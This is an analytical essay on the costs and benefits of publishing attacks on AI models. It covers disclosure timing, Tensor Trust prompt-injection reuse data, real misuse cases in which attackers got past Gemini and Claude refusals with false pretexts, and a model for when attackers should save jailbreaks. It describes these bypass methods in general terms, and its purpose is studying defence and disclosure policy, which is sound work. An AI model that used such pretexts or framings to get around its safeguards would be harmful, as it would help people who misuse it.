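Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw attracts 10 attacks a week. With limited disclosure, the attacks run from week 12 to week 40, and with full disclosure, from week 2 to week 30. Full disclosure makes the attacks both start and end 10 weeks earlier, so E and L are both 10 weeks and there are 280 attacks either way. The victims can still differ, because early attacks hit everyone before they are ready, while late ones mostly hit organisations that are slow to patch.

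Disclosure may end attacks sooner partly because it puts pressure on software makers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that disclosure made a patch 137% more likely and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Software makers were also slower to respond to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center had not handled, so a coordinator may help too.

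Releasing working attack code seems to have a worse effect than announcing a flaw. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* draws on data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before a patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, but organisations did not fix the flaw any sooner, and security companies took longer to produce signatures for detecting the attacks. In the formula, E is 14 weeks and L is about zero.

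Cyentia's finding is compatible with Mitra and Ransbotham's if the warning prompts defenders to act and the exploit code mainly helps attackers. That would favour announcing that a weakness exists before publishing how to exploit it. Cyentia also reports that flaws with public exploit code are exploited about 15 times as much as those without, but this comparison is weaker evidence, because people probably write code for the flaws that attackers would have wanted to use anyway.

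Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. All of 2026 has been such a period, with monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

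### How quickly attackers act now

These studies are old, and attackers seem to have become much faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a dataset called the Zero Day Clock, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a series from Google. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, worked from open records. Their results differ enormously:

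| Data | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 43 severe flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation | Average of 3 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure to first exploit | Median of 771 days for 2018 and 0 days for 2025–2026 |
| Google | Patch to exploitation | Average of 63 days in 2018 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2,389 flaws first recorded as exploited after disclosure | Disclosure to first record of exploitation | Median of 298 days |

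The last figure is so high partly because most of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The apparent fall since 2018 is partly due to slow cases missing from the recent figures, since a flaw published in 2018 has had eight years to be exploited and one published in 2026 has had only a few months. Attackers have probably become faster, but the data can't show by how much, and *Certifying Ghosts* acknowledges that the data don't prove AI is the cause.

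A negative interval means that attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out. They may not have found it themselves, because some flaws are public before a patch exists. The 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied are better evidence that attackers don't always need publication, since those attacks began before disclosure. But both kinds of evidence come only from the small share of flaws that anyone exploits. An earlier study, covered by Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, found that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws after a year.

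Defenders have not kept pace with attackers. Moody's found that flaws attackers are known to be exploiting take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted that AI would make turning disclosures into working attacks much faster, which would most hurt organisations that patch slowly.

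AI may also make vague warnings more revealing. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it was about. If that becomes common, announcing that a weakness exists will sometimes reveal nearly as much as describing it.

### More disclosures without more exploitation

The best recent evidence for publication comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of thirteen large US firms that used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The US firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which had no access, and the US firms took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

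Attackers could read all the new disclosures, but they did not exploit more flaws. They exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published flaws within three months, both before and after the firms got access. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as the earlier ones on a standard prediction score. Compared with other large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in proportion to disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws.

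The data rule out a doubling of the number of flaws exploited, but not a moderate change. By contrast, Google's broader count, which Greig also reports, rose from 127 newly disclosed flaws exploited in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google attributes the rise mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws. Much of the rise may have been in other companies' products.

The firms in Mosk's study also disclosed flaws in software that they or their partners could repair. An outsider who publishes an attack on an AI model does not control the fix.

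### What differs for AI models

Exploiting a software flaw usually takes some technical work, even with a good description, but many jailbreaks are ordinary text or an image that a reader can copy into a chat window. This favours attackers, because far more people can use an attack they couldn't have found themselves. But an attack that is easy to copy may also be easy to find. If a simple change of wording defeats a chatbot, many misusers would have discovered it or heard of it from a friend without the publication. Publication helps attackers most when an attack is hard to find and easy to copy, such as an altered image that took a researcher weeks to develop but that a reader can upload in seconds.

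Fixes for AI models are also less complete, which favours attackers. A software patch normally removes the flaw, whereas retraining a model or adding a filter may stop only some versions of an attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier reason for excluding model security issues from its bug bounty: "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In the formula, a partial fix means that some attacks never end, so there is less to offset their earlier start.

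Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 attackers would find a jailbreak on their own, that 100 would have it after publication, and that publication is the only way to get it fixed. Publication then reduces misuse only if the fix stops more than 70% of attempts. Public warnings to operators of open models involve the same trade-off, since the protection has to outweigh the larger number of attackers.

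Attackers who have a copy of a fix can also practise against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a text generator called Grover, whose creators also built a detector for its output. Once the detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many new examples. A paper that releases a developer's safety filter along with an attack could help misusers in the same way.

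Central control of closed models greatly helps defenders, because the developer can fix a flaw without waiting for customers to install anything. With other software, that wait can be long. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within 22 days, but took more than 900 days to do the same for SAP and Linux software.

The developer of a closed chatbot can also avoid the spike in attacks that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found when makers patched secret flaws. A software patch is usually public, so attackers can study it and go after users who haven't installed it. A chatbot's developer can change a filter without showing anyone how it works, and no users are left on the old version. If the fix works, a researcher who publishes afterwards gives attackers much less to use than someone who publishes a patched software flaw.

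This supports waiting more than immediate publication, but only if the developer acts on the report, which isn't guaranteed given the record of current reporting channels. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises the problem of attacks that work on several companies' models. Waiting helps less in those cases because one company's fix doesn't protect the others' models.

Open-weight models are closer to the slow end of Cyentia's range, or beyond it, since some copies may never change. This favours attackers who aim prompt injections or adversarial images at somebody else's copy. Publication can make these attacks happen sooner, and they can keep working on each copy until its operator replaces the model or adds a defence.

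Jailbreaks of open models have no close parallel in software. People who install software patches are usually protecting themselves, but someone who jailbreaks their own copy of a model has no reason to install a fix. Publishing the jailbreak therefore can't end the misuse sooner. In principle this also favours attackers, but they gain little from the jailbreak because they can use uncensored models instead.

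Mosk's finding about attackers' limited capacity may carry over to jailbreaks of closed models. A software attacker may want several exploits because different flaws can open different systems, but someone seeking forbidden help from one chatbot may need only one working jailbreak. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites research showing that even software attackers kept using the same exploits for up to two or three years before switching to others on a large scale.

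If misusers behave similarly, the tenth paper on an already vulnerable chatbot helps them little. Defenders can still learn something from each paper, which shifts the balance of benefit towards them. A paper would be most dangerous if it appeared after the developer had stopped every other known jailbreak, because misusers would then have nothing else to use.

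## Who reuses published attacks on AI systems

The first premise of the argument from accessibility is that attackers can find weaknesses themselves, so they don't need papers. Testing this premise requires knowing where people who misuse AI models get their attacks. A developer can often see what a misuser typed, but not whether the idea came from a paper, a forum, a friend or the misuser's own experiments. The most complete records come from an online game that logged every attack its players made.

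### A game that recorded every attack

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is a study of Tensor Trust, a game that researchers released in 2023. Each player owned a virtual bank account and wrote instructions for a language model that guarded it. Other players typed messages to the model and took some of the money if they got it to grant them access. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call these attacks prompt injections, although players typed them directly.

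The game showed players the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and whether the attack had worked. Its designers wanted players to use this history to repair their defences, and expected them to copy successful attacks too. Readers of an attack paper can likewise use it to repair defences or to copy the attack.

The data cover 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Players aimed 415,644 of these attacks at each other, and the rest were tests, either on their own defences or in a practice area. The attacks on other players succeeded 7.9% of the time.

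Chen and colleagues compared attacks a player had received with attacks the same player had not. Comparing players who received an attack with players who didn't would be misleading, because active players both send and receive more attacks. For each of about 246,000 received attacks, the researchers picked up to five others that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among players with similar balances and the same guarding model. The player had not received any of these and did not receive them in the next two weeks. The researchers then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week.

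| What happened to the player | Share of texts the player then used |
|---|---|
| The attack broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| It failed but revealed the account's access code | 7.4% |
| It nearly worked | 1.0% |
| It failed | 0.72% |
| The player never received it (the comparison) | 0.03% |

The first and last rows are not fully comparable, because every attack in the first row had just worked and many in the last row presumably had not. But when the researchers compared the same text in both situations and adjusted for its popularity, receiving an attack that worked still raised the chance of using it by 8.8 percentage points. Players might also have learned the attacks by talking to the attacker outside the game. If so, they should also have picked up the attacker's other texts, but they used those no more often than the comparison texts.

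Players copied successful attacks quickly, and 81% of the reuse in the first two weeks came within a day. They also copied selectively, reusing near misses about as rarely as plain failures. In most near misses, the model's reply read as if it had granted access, but the attacker got no money. If misusers behave the same way, convincing evidence that an attack works may do as much to spread it as describing it does.

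### How many successful attacks players found themselves

The 0.03% figure is not the chance that an attacker finds an attack unaided. It counts only texts with the same wording, and a player who never received a certain text could have written a different one that worked just as well. A better test of the premise is where the successful attacks came from:

| Origin of the attacker's text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
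|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was the first in the game to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a close variant | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker had no record of receiving it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

These figures leave out very short texts and attacks that simply entered a stolen access code. They give the premise some support, since nearly half of the successes came from texts that nobody had used in the game before. (Some of those players may have copied their text from a website, which the game could not record.)

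Attackers who wrote something new needed about 24 attempts per success, while those who used a text they had received needed about six. Part of the difference may reflect skill, because the players who copied most were also the most active. Even so, copying a working text probably saved a good deal of effort, which helps even an attacker who could eventually have succeeded alone.

Some of these players would have found another attack that worked if the game had kept attack texts secret, so the 23.2% is also not the share of successes that secrecy would have prevented.

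### Active attackers and newcomers

Players were no more likely to attack someone after receiving a successful attack than after receiving a failed one. About 40% did so in the following week in both cases. But they were more likely to reuse the text of an attack that had succeeded. Receiving a successful attack rather than a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, and by only 0.4 points among those who had made none.

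Very few players learned to attack from the attacks they received. Of the 3,244 who attacked others, 77 had received an attack before making their first, and only six made that first attack with a text they had received.

In the formula N × s × m × h, the attack history raised s, the share of attackers who had a given attack, but seems to have barely changed N, the number of attackers. The earlier worked examples assumed that publication has the same effect. The game is weak evidence that this assumption holds elsewhere, because all the players had already signed up to play.

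### Repairing and copying after the same attack

Chen and colleagues also followed 12,531 cases in which a family of nearly identical attacks broke a player's defence for the first time. In 27% of them, the player came back to the game within a week. Of the players who came back, 32% had changed their defence within an hour and 78% within a week. Of these returning players, 15% also used an attack from the same family on somebody else within an hour, and 45% did so within a week.

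The repairs helped. In 203 cases, attackers tried the same family of attacks on both the repaired account and other players' accounts, before and after the repair. The attacks' success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more on the repaired accounts than on the others. When the researchers counted only the exact text that had broken the defence, the difference was 47.4 points. Players, like some AI developers, seem to have been better at stopping the attack they had seen than variants of it.

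The study can't show whether having an attack history made players safer overall, because every player had one. A player's repair protected only that player's account, so a copied attack still threatened all the others. Much the same is true of operators of open-weight models, whose repairs protect only their own deployments.

Only 21% of the breaches led to a changed defence within a week, counting the players who never came back. Many of the breached accounts were probably abandoned, and a company that runs an AI product should pay more attention than someone who has lost interest in a game. But defenders benefit from information about an attack only if they read it.

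### How far the game resembles real misuse

Tensor Trust rewarded its players with virtual money for attacking and never punished them for it, while a real misuser risks losing an account or going to prison. The players were interested enough in AI to join, and the models they attacked date from 2023. All the attacks were text, so the study doesn't directly apply to altered images.

Copying an attack from a paper also usually takes more work than copying one in the game did. A player saw a short text that had just worked on their own account, and most other accounts had the same kind of guard. Someone reading a paper has to find it, understand it and work out whether the attack still succeeds on the model they care about. Copying from papers should therefore be rarer, except when a paper includes a working prompt or image that a reader can try at once.

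The players also had to defeat a defence that someone else had set up, so the game resembles an attack on another person's AI assistant more than a jailbreak of an open model.

### What Google has seen attackers do

Google publishes regular reports on how hackers misuse AI, based partly on what they ask its Gemini chatbot. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the January 2025 report identified state-backed groups from more than 20 countries, none of which had found novel techniques. Fortune (2025) describes one group that tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts to get code for a tool that knocks websites offline. Google said its safeguards restricted such content.

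Real attackers therefore copy public jailbreaks, at least sometimes. The episode also shows why copying can fail, since developers can read public jailbreaks too and block them. The prompts may not have come from research, because people also share jailbreaks on forums and social media.

Later in 2025, attackers had more success with simple lies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini for help with a computer system it had broken into. When Gemini refused, the group claimed to be competing in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and then used the same excuse in many other requests. Members of an Iranian group posed as students or said they were writing an academic article. In the same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had told Claude it was running defensive security tests.

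Attackers can think of such an excuse without reading a paper. The China-linked group tried its story after a refusal and, in Google's judgement, appeared to learn from the result. This is about as close as public evidence comes to showing that attackers discover a jailbreak for themselves, and it supports the first premise for simple jailbreaks like this one. Google closed the accounts and trained Gemini to resist such requests.

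The same report describes malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight Qwen model for commands to collect documents from victims' computers. The commands were ordinary, and Google's account mentions no jailbreak.

In 2026, attackers still posed as security experts, but some had also begun to use published security research on a large scale. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Someone had repackaged the collection so that an AI model could use it to look for similar flaws. A North Korean group sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

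Those sources were about software, not the safeguards of AI models, but they weaken the argument that attack papers are harmless because few criminals read research. A criminal with a capable AI model doesn't have to read or understand a paper, because the model can summarise it and may be able to write the missing code. This could also make old papers useful to attackers.

The May report also contains evidence for the first premise. Criminals had obtained an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it on a large scale. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them find the flaw and build the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. If AI can help attackers find software flaws, it may soon help more of them find jailbreaks.

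By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work without supervision. Such agents could make publication matter less, because they could search for a jailbreak without help from a paper. They could also make it matter more by turning a published method into a working attack faster than a person would.

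### Learning a jailbreak from a trainer

Some people who misuse AI learn from others. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, studied how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI chatbots, drawing mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members (Mohammed, 2026, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*). The former members told her that AI had helped with planning attacks, making bombs and producing propaganda.

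Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that foreign operatives trained Boko Haram members to use AI chatbots on laptops equipped to hide their location and encrypt their files. The in-person training included jailbreaking, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Members also lied to the chatbots about their purposes and used several accounts, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). They got past some of the safeguards, but not all.

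Fighters who learn jailbreaks from a trainer don't need to read research, but it may still have made a difference to them, because the trainer had to learn the techniques somewhere. A paper with one malicious reader could reach a whole organisation if that reader teaches the others. The interviews don't establish whether the trainer could have taught these techniques without published research, which is the important question for a group like this.

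Former members may also misremember or exaggerate, and 27 people can't represent every armed group. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, so most of what they describe concerns models that developers have since replaced.

Some people may not need a jailbreak. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes February 2026 tests by the company Alice of whether leading models would help lone attackers explore dangerous weapons. GNET concludes that an ordinary, convincing conversation is often enough. If so, a paper about a sophisticated jailbreak gives such people little extra help until developers block the simpler approaches.

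### Two cases of image abuse

The best-known cases of people misusing commercial image generators also involved fairly simple methods. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members had collected customers' exposed login credentials and used them to get into AI services. They altered what the services would do and sold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

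The group depended on stolen access, which no attack paper would have given them. It is less clear where they learned to defeat the safeguards. A published jailbreak could have helped with that, and groups that sell ready-made access could spread a difficult attack to customers with no technical skill.

The second case needed even less expertise. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok often did so. Some of the pictures were of children. Many users posted the request in plain language under someone's photograph. Users don't need a jailbreak when a plain request works, so better safeguards would have protected far more victims than secrecy about attacks.

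The same is true of the thousands of modified open image models that people have made to depict particular individuals. None of these cases required the kind of altered image that researchers spend days optimising. We can learn little from them about what would happen if companies blocked all the easy methods, because people who misuse models would then have a stronger reason to try the hard ones.

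### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

The well-known cases of real misuse involve excuses, stolen accounts and plain requests, but these are the cases that companies and journalists are most likely to discover. They are therefore weak evidence that attack papers play almost no part in misuse.

A developer can usually recognise a copied jailbreak that has circulated for months, but it may not notice a new one, particularly if the attack makes a harmful request look harmless. In an invented example, 100 people jailbreak a model with prompts from a forum and 20 with a method adapted from a paper. If the developer catches 60% of the first group but only 5% of the second, it will catch 60 people who used the forum and one who used the paper. Those who used the paper are 17% of the misusers but less than 2% of those caught.

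When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer cannot see any misuse. Even with closed models, Google describes attackers increasingly buying access through intermediaries that register accounts in bulk, so it is hard to tell how many people are behind the accounts. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may leave out attacks that still work.

Juelich told HSToday that people had significantly underestimated terrorist groups' use of AI. She learned about this use by interviewing former fighters, most of whom would probably never have appeared in a company's report.

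It is also hard to collect evidence that a paper did help someone. Someone who misuses a model after reading a paper and rewriting its method in their own words leaves no trace of the source. Investigators would need their browsing history or a confession, and have little reason to look for either when the crime is clear without it.

### Why attackers might save their best jailbreaks

Known attacks may also be unrepresentative because some attackers could be keeping their best jailbreaks for later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, sets out a simple model in which an attacker with a new jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model. Waiting makes the jailbreak more valuable if it still works, but increases the chance that somebody will have found and blocked it.

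Let D be the delay in months, h the jailbreak's half-life (the time in which its chance of still working falls by half) and t the time in which AI capabilities double. The expected value of the jailbreak, compared with using it today, is

value = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more an attacker could do with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

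D = h/ln 2 − t,

or no delay if this is negative. The essay takes t to be about 4.3 months, from estimates by the evaluation group METR of how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing. The half-life is much less certain, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it today |
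|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, an attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. Waiting only six months would already give an expected value of 1.7, so the exact delay isn't critical.

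The model rests on the assumptions that attackers plan this carefully, that developers keep improving their safeguards, and that each doubling of capabilities adds the same amount of value. The result depends heavily on the last one. If value doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak had a longer half-life than that would do best to wait forever, which is absurd. If stronger models were no more useful to the attacker, waiting would have no benefit.

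The model also leaves out impatience. A scammer who needs money now will value a payment next year much less than one today. If a six-month delay halves a payment's value to the scammer, the best delay for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life falls from 13 months to about six weeks. An attacker who can easily find more jailbreaks also has little reason to save one. Hoarding therefore makes most sense for patient, well-funded groups such as intelligence agencies. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some of them are doing this, by analogy with the software flaws that governments and others secretly stockpile, but the essay offers no direct evidence.

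If such stockpiles exist, they support the first premise, because the most capable attackers would not need papers. The public record would also make current safeguards look stronger than they are. Attack research would then help defenders, since a researcher who independently finds a stockpiled jailbreak can get it blocked before anyone uses it.

More research should also shorten the half-life of jailbreaks in general. In the model, cutting the half-life from 12 months to three reduces the expected value of a new jailbreak from 1.9 to 1.0. Attackers would also no longer have a reason to wait, so some would use their jailbreaks sooner, on weaker models.

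## How research ethics weighs the risk and what authors withhold

Researchers must decide what to publish before anyone knows who will use it. Many explain the decision in an ethics statement, a short passage that covers possible misuse, contact with developers and anything they withheld. Some conferences now require these statements, which usually include the argument from accessibility.

### Five ethics statements

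Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, got three image generators to make forbidden pictures by rewording the requests. The generators from Google and OpenAI are closed, while Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL is open. The table compares Mukhopadhyay's ethics statement with four others:

| Work and type of attack | Why publishing is acceptable | Who heard about it first | What the researchers released and withheld |
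|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, images and sound | Attackers probably know already, awareness brings improvements, and lessons for defence outweigh the risk | "Providers", before publication | Described the methods; withheld "exploitable details" |
| Mukhopadhyay, image generation | A shared benchmark is worth more to safety research than the risk it creates | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, before submission | Released the code, all the prompts and a few images; withheld most images |
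| Cui, Pang and colleagues, images with text | The attack builds on published methods, and its value for defence outweighs the added risk | The affected developers, before the work spreads widely | Released the code |
| *ADVERSA*, text | The techniques are widely known | No developer | Released the testing software and a model that writes attacks; withheld the successful prompts |
| Maple and colleagues, text | They don't claim that the risk is low | Model providers under a standing policy, plus member organisations and outside experts | Released grades and pooled results; withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks |

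Kumar and colleagues rely on the premise that attackers can find the weakness themselves, but give no evidence for it. They could have made a better case from their own literature review, because several of their techniques come from earlier papers. Cui, Pang and colleagues do argue that their methods were already public, and *ADVERSA* makes the same argument. Citing earlier papers shows that an idea was available, but not whether the earlier versions work as well on current models, which is often what a new paper tests.

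Four of the statements mention contact with developers, but none reports a fix. Mukhopadhyay acknowledges this. A fix to Stable Diffusion XL would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Kumar and colleagues don't name a company or give a date, so readers can't tell how long developers had to respond.

Several of the researchers expect publication to help defenders more than attackers, but none of them measured how much it helps either side. Nobody argues that misusers could get the same help elsewhere, although that would be the best defence for publishing the attack on Stable Diffusion XL, since misusers can use modified copies of the model instead.

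Researchers don't always withhold what would limit the danger they describe. Mukhopadhyay held back most of the pictures but released the prompts and code that produce them. Withholding the pictures spares readers and the people they defame, but the prompts are more useful to anyone who wants to make more. Kumar and colleagues omitted "exploitable details", yet they stress elsewhere that their attacks take little expertise and only common tools. If so, a description of the technique may be enough for many attackers.

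### When the technique is already known

*ADVERSA* tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them at the first message. The author did not report the jailbreaks to any of the three companies, arguing that the attacks used widely known ways of framing a request and revealed "no novel technical vulnerability".

This is a reasonable argument against delaying publication, because an embargo can't protect anyone from an idea that is already public. It is a weaker argument against reporting the attacks to the companies. They presumably knew about such framings, but they may not have known that these versions of their models were still vulnerable to them, or which wording worked. Emailing them the four successful conversations would have taken little effort, even if developers often don't reply to such emails.

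The author withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help people misuse models. That undermines the reason for telling nobody, since wording that is new to attackers is probably new to developers too.

Releasing the attacker model is a further problem, because withholding four prompts offers limited protection when anyone can download a model that writes new ones. The author trained it because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks (in early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the time). However, the model wasn't very reliable. It sometimes refused to attack, and in longer early tests it drifted from its goal and began thanking the other model for its insights. It may also add little, since misusers can find other uncensored models to write attacks. The ethics statement would have been stronger if it had made this last argument and supported it with a comparison.

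### An audit of 54 papers

Five statements are too few to show how common such gaps are. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited 54 papers that introduce AI agents for hacking into computer systems. (The figures here come from a 2026 revision, based on searches in June of that year.) They found 35 of the papers in a database of published research and another 19, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, two AI models repeated the scoring, and both researchers settled the disagreements.

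| What the papers report | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment from the agent | 49 | 91% |
| Ethical considerations of any kind | 37 | 68% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| Both harms and benefits | 24 | 44% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms, with a decision to go ahead | 4 | 7% |
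| Deliberately getting past a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| Telling the model's developer about the bypass | 0 | 0% |

Of the 31 papers that mention misuse, 19 still came with public code or attack prompts. Papers that released such material were more likely to mention misuse than those that didn't (70% against 44%), perhaps because their authors felt more obliged to discuss it.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of a concrete step. A paper counted only if its researchers disclosed a flaw, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Happe and Cito's broadest definition also counts general security advice and treats any unreleased code as a precaution, which raises the number from 8 papers to 38. The audit also covers only what researchers reported, and some may have told a developer about a bypass without mentioning it. Three teams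 did contact developers about dangerous abilities they had seen in a model.

These percentages probably don't carry over to multimodal attack papers. Researchers building a hacking agent get past a chatbot's refusals only so they can run their experiment, and Happe and Cito suspect that such researchers now see this as normal. In a paper about jailbreaks, the bypass is the main result, so the authors have more reason to report it to developers. Four of the five statements in the earlier table mention contact with developers, though those five aren't a random sample. Nine papers are also too few for a firm conclusion about other research. Even if a quarter of all such papers reported their bypasses, there would be a 7.5% chance that none of nine did (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075).

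The tendency to name a danger without reducing it seems more likely to carry over, since writing a paragraph about misuse takes much less work than developing a defence. But whether a paper has an ethics section is a poor measure of how much it helps defenders. The main text of *The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) has a section on limitations and none on ethics, but it tests defences against the paper's attack, which uses a series of images and messages. Checking the whole conversation for harmful content cut the success rate to below 8%, while checking only the generated images barely helped. Against a less conspicuous version of the attack, checking the whole conversation still let 66% to 86% of attempts through. A developer could learn more from these results than from a general warning about misuse.

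### What reviewers ask for

Computer security conferences have begun to write detailed ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper that handles ethics inadequately.

USENIX Security requires the most from authors. They must include an ethics section, identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms or list the ones that remain. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section too. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules if their work raises ethical questions, and NDSS expects authors to consider the consequences of both the research and its publication. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance.

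Four of the six conferences draw directly or indirectly on the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 guide to ethics in computer research. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Beneficence includes weighing harms against benefits. Justice matters for attack papers because the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. For example, a paper about a jailbreak might lead to a safer chatbot for its customers, but before the chatbot is fixed, scammers might use the jailbreak to write emails to people who have never used it.

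Neither these principles nor the conference rules in Happe and Cito's comparison call for an estimate of marginal risk. An author can describe serious harms and large benefits without saying how much of either depends on publication. The USENIX requirement to justify the decision comes closest, because to justify it well, authors would have to consider what would happen if they didn't publish.

Requiring a numerical estimate would probably produce false precision, because little is known about how many people misuse these attacks or how much harm each one does. A simpler rule would require authors to say which alternative they compared publication with. Kumar and colleagues justify disclosure partly on the grounds that public awareness leads to improvements. That is a sensible reason to disclose rather than tell nobody, but it doesn't explain why a paper was better than a private report,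 or a full paper better than one with fewer details.

The disclosure rules also leave unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Four of the conferences ask authors who find a vulnerability to coordinate its disclosure. Happe and Cito think this should include bypasses of a model's safeguards, but an author who follows the reasoning in *ADVERSA* could decide that a jailbreak using familiar methods is not a vulnerability. The rules would settle the matter if they mentioned jailbreaks explicitly.

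University ethics boards are unlikely to fill these gaps. They exist mainly to protect people who take part in research, and an experiment on a chatbot may have no participants. *ADVERSA* gives this as the reason the study needed no review. Protecting people whom a jailbreak might later harm is outside a board's usual task.

Happe and Cito are sceptical that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them with better paperwork. They cite an audit of broader-impact statements in papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as a sign that an ethics requirement doesn't by itself make researchers deal with harms. They would rather conferences asked authors what concrete steps prevent misuse and how much remaining harm they accept.

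They also want authors to consider how better AI models would change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers noted that such models could make their agents more dangerous. Better models could raise or lower the risk from a jailbreak, because the next version of the chatbot may resist the attack, but a better coding assistant could make the attack easier to carry out.

### The MLCommons criteria applied to an image attack

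MLCommons has more specific criteria for deciding what to release, which Maple and colleagues wrote for a benchmark of text attacks. The criteria are how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easily attackers could exploit it on a large scale, whether anyone can fix it, and what further consequences it might have. Researchers can apply the same criteria to image attacks.

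Imagine that a researcher can alter a photograph of a receipt so that a model reads $20 as $200. Companies use the model to approve their employees' expenses. The criteria give different answers for an open model and a closed one:

| Criterion | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Employers lose money, usually in small amounts | The same |
| Transfer | Probably works on many products that use the model, and possibly on closed models | Unknown until the researcher tests other models |
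| Scale | Fraudsters can prepare and test many images in private | Fraudsters have to test images on the service, where the developer may notice |
| Ability to fix | Each company must update its copy or add a check | The developer can protect every customer |
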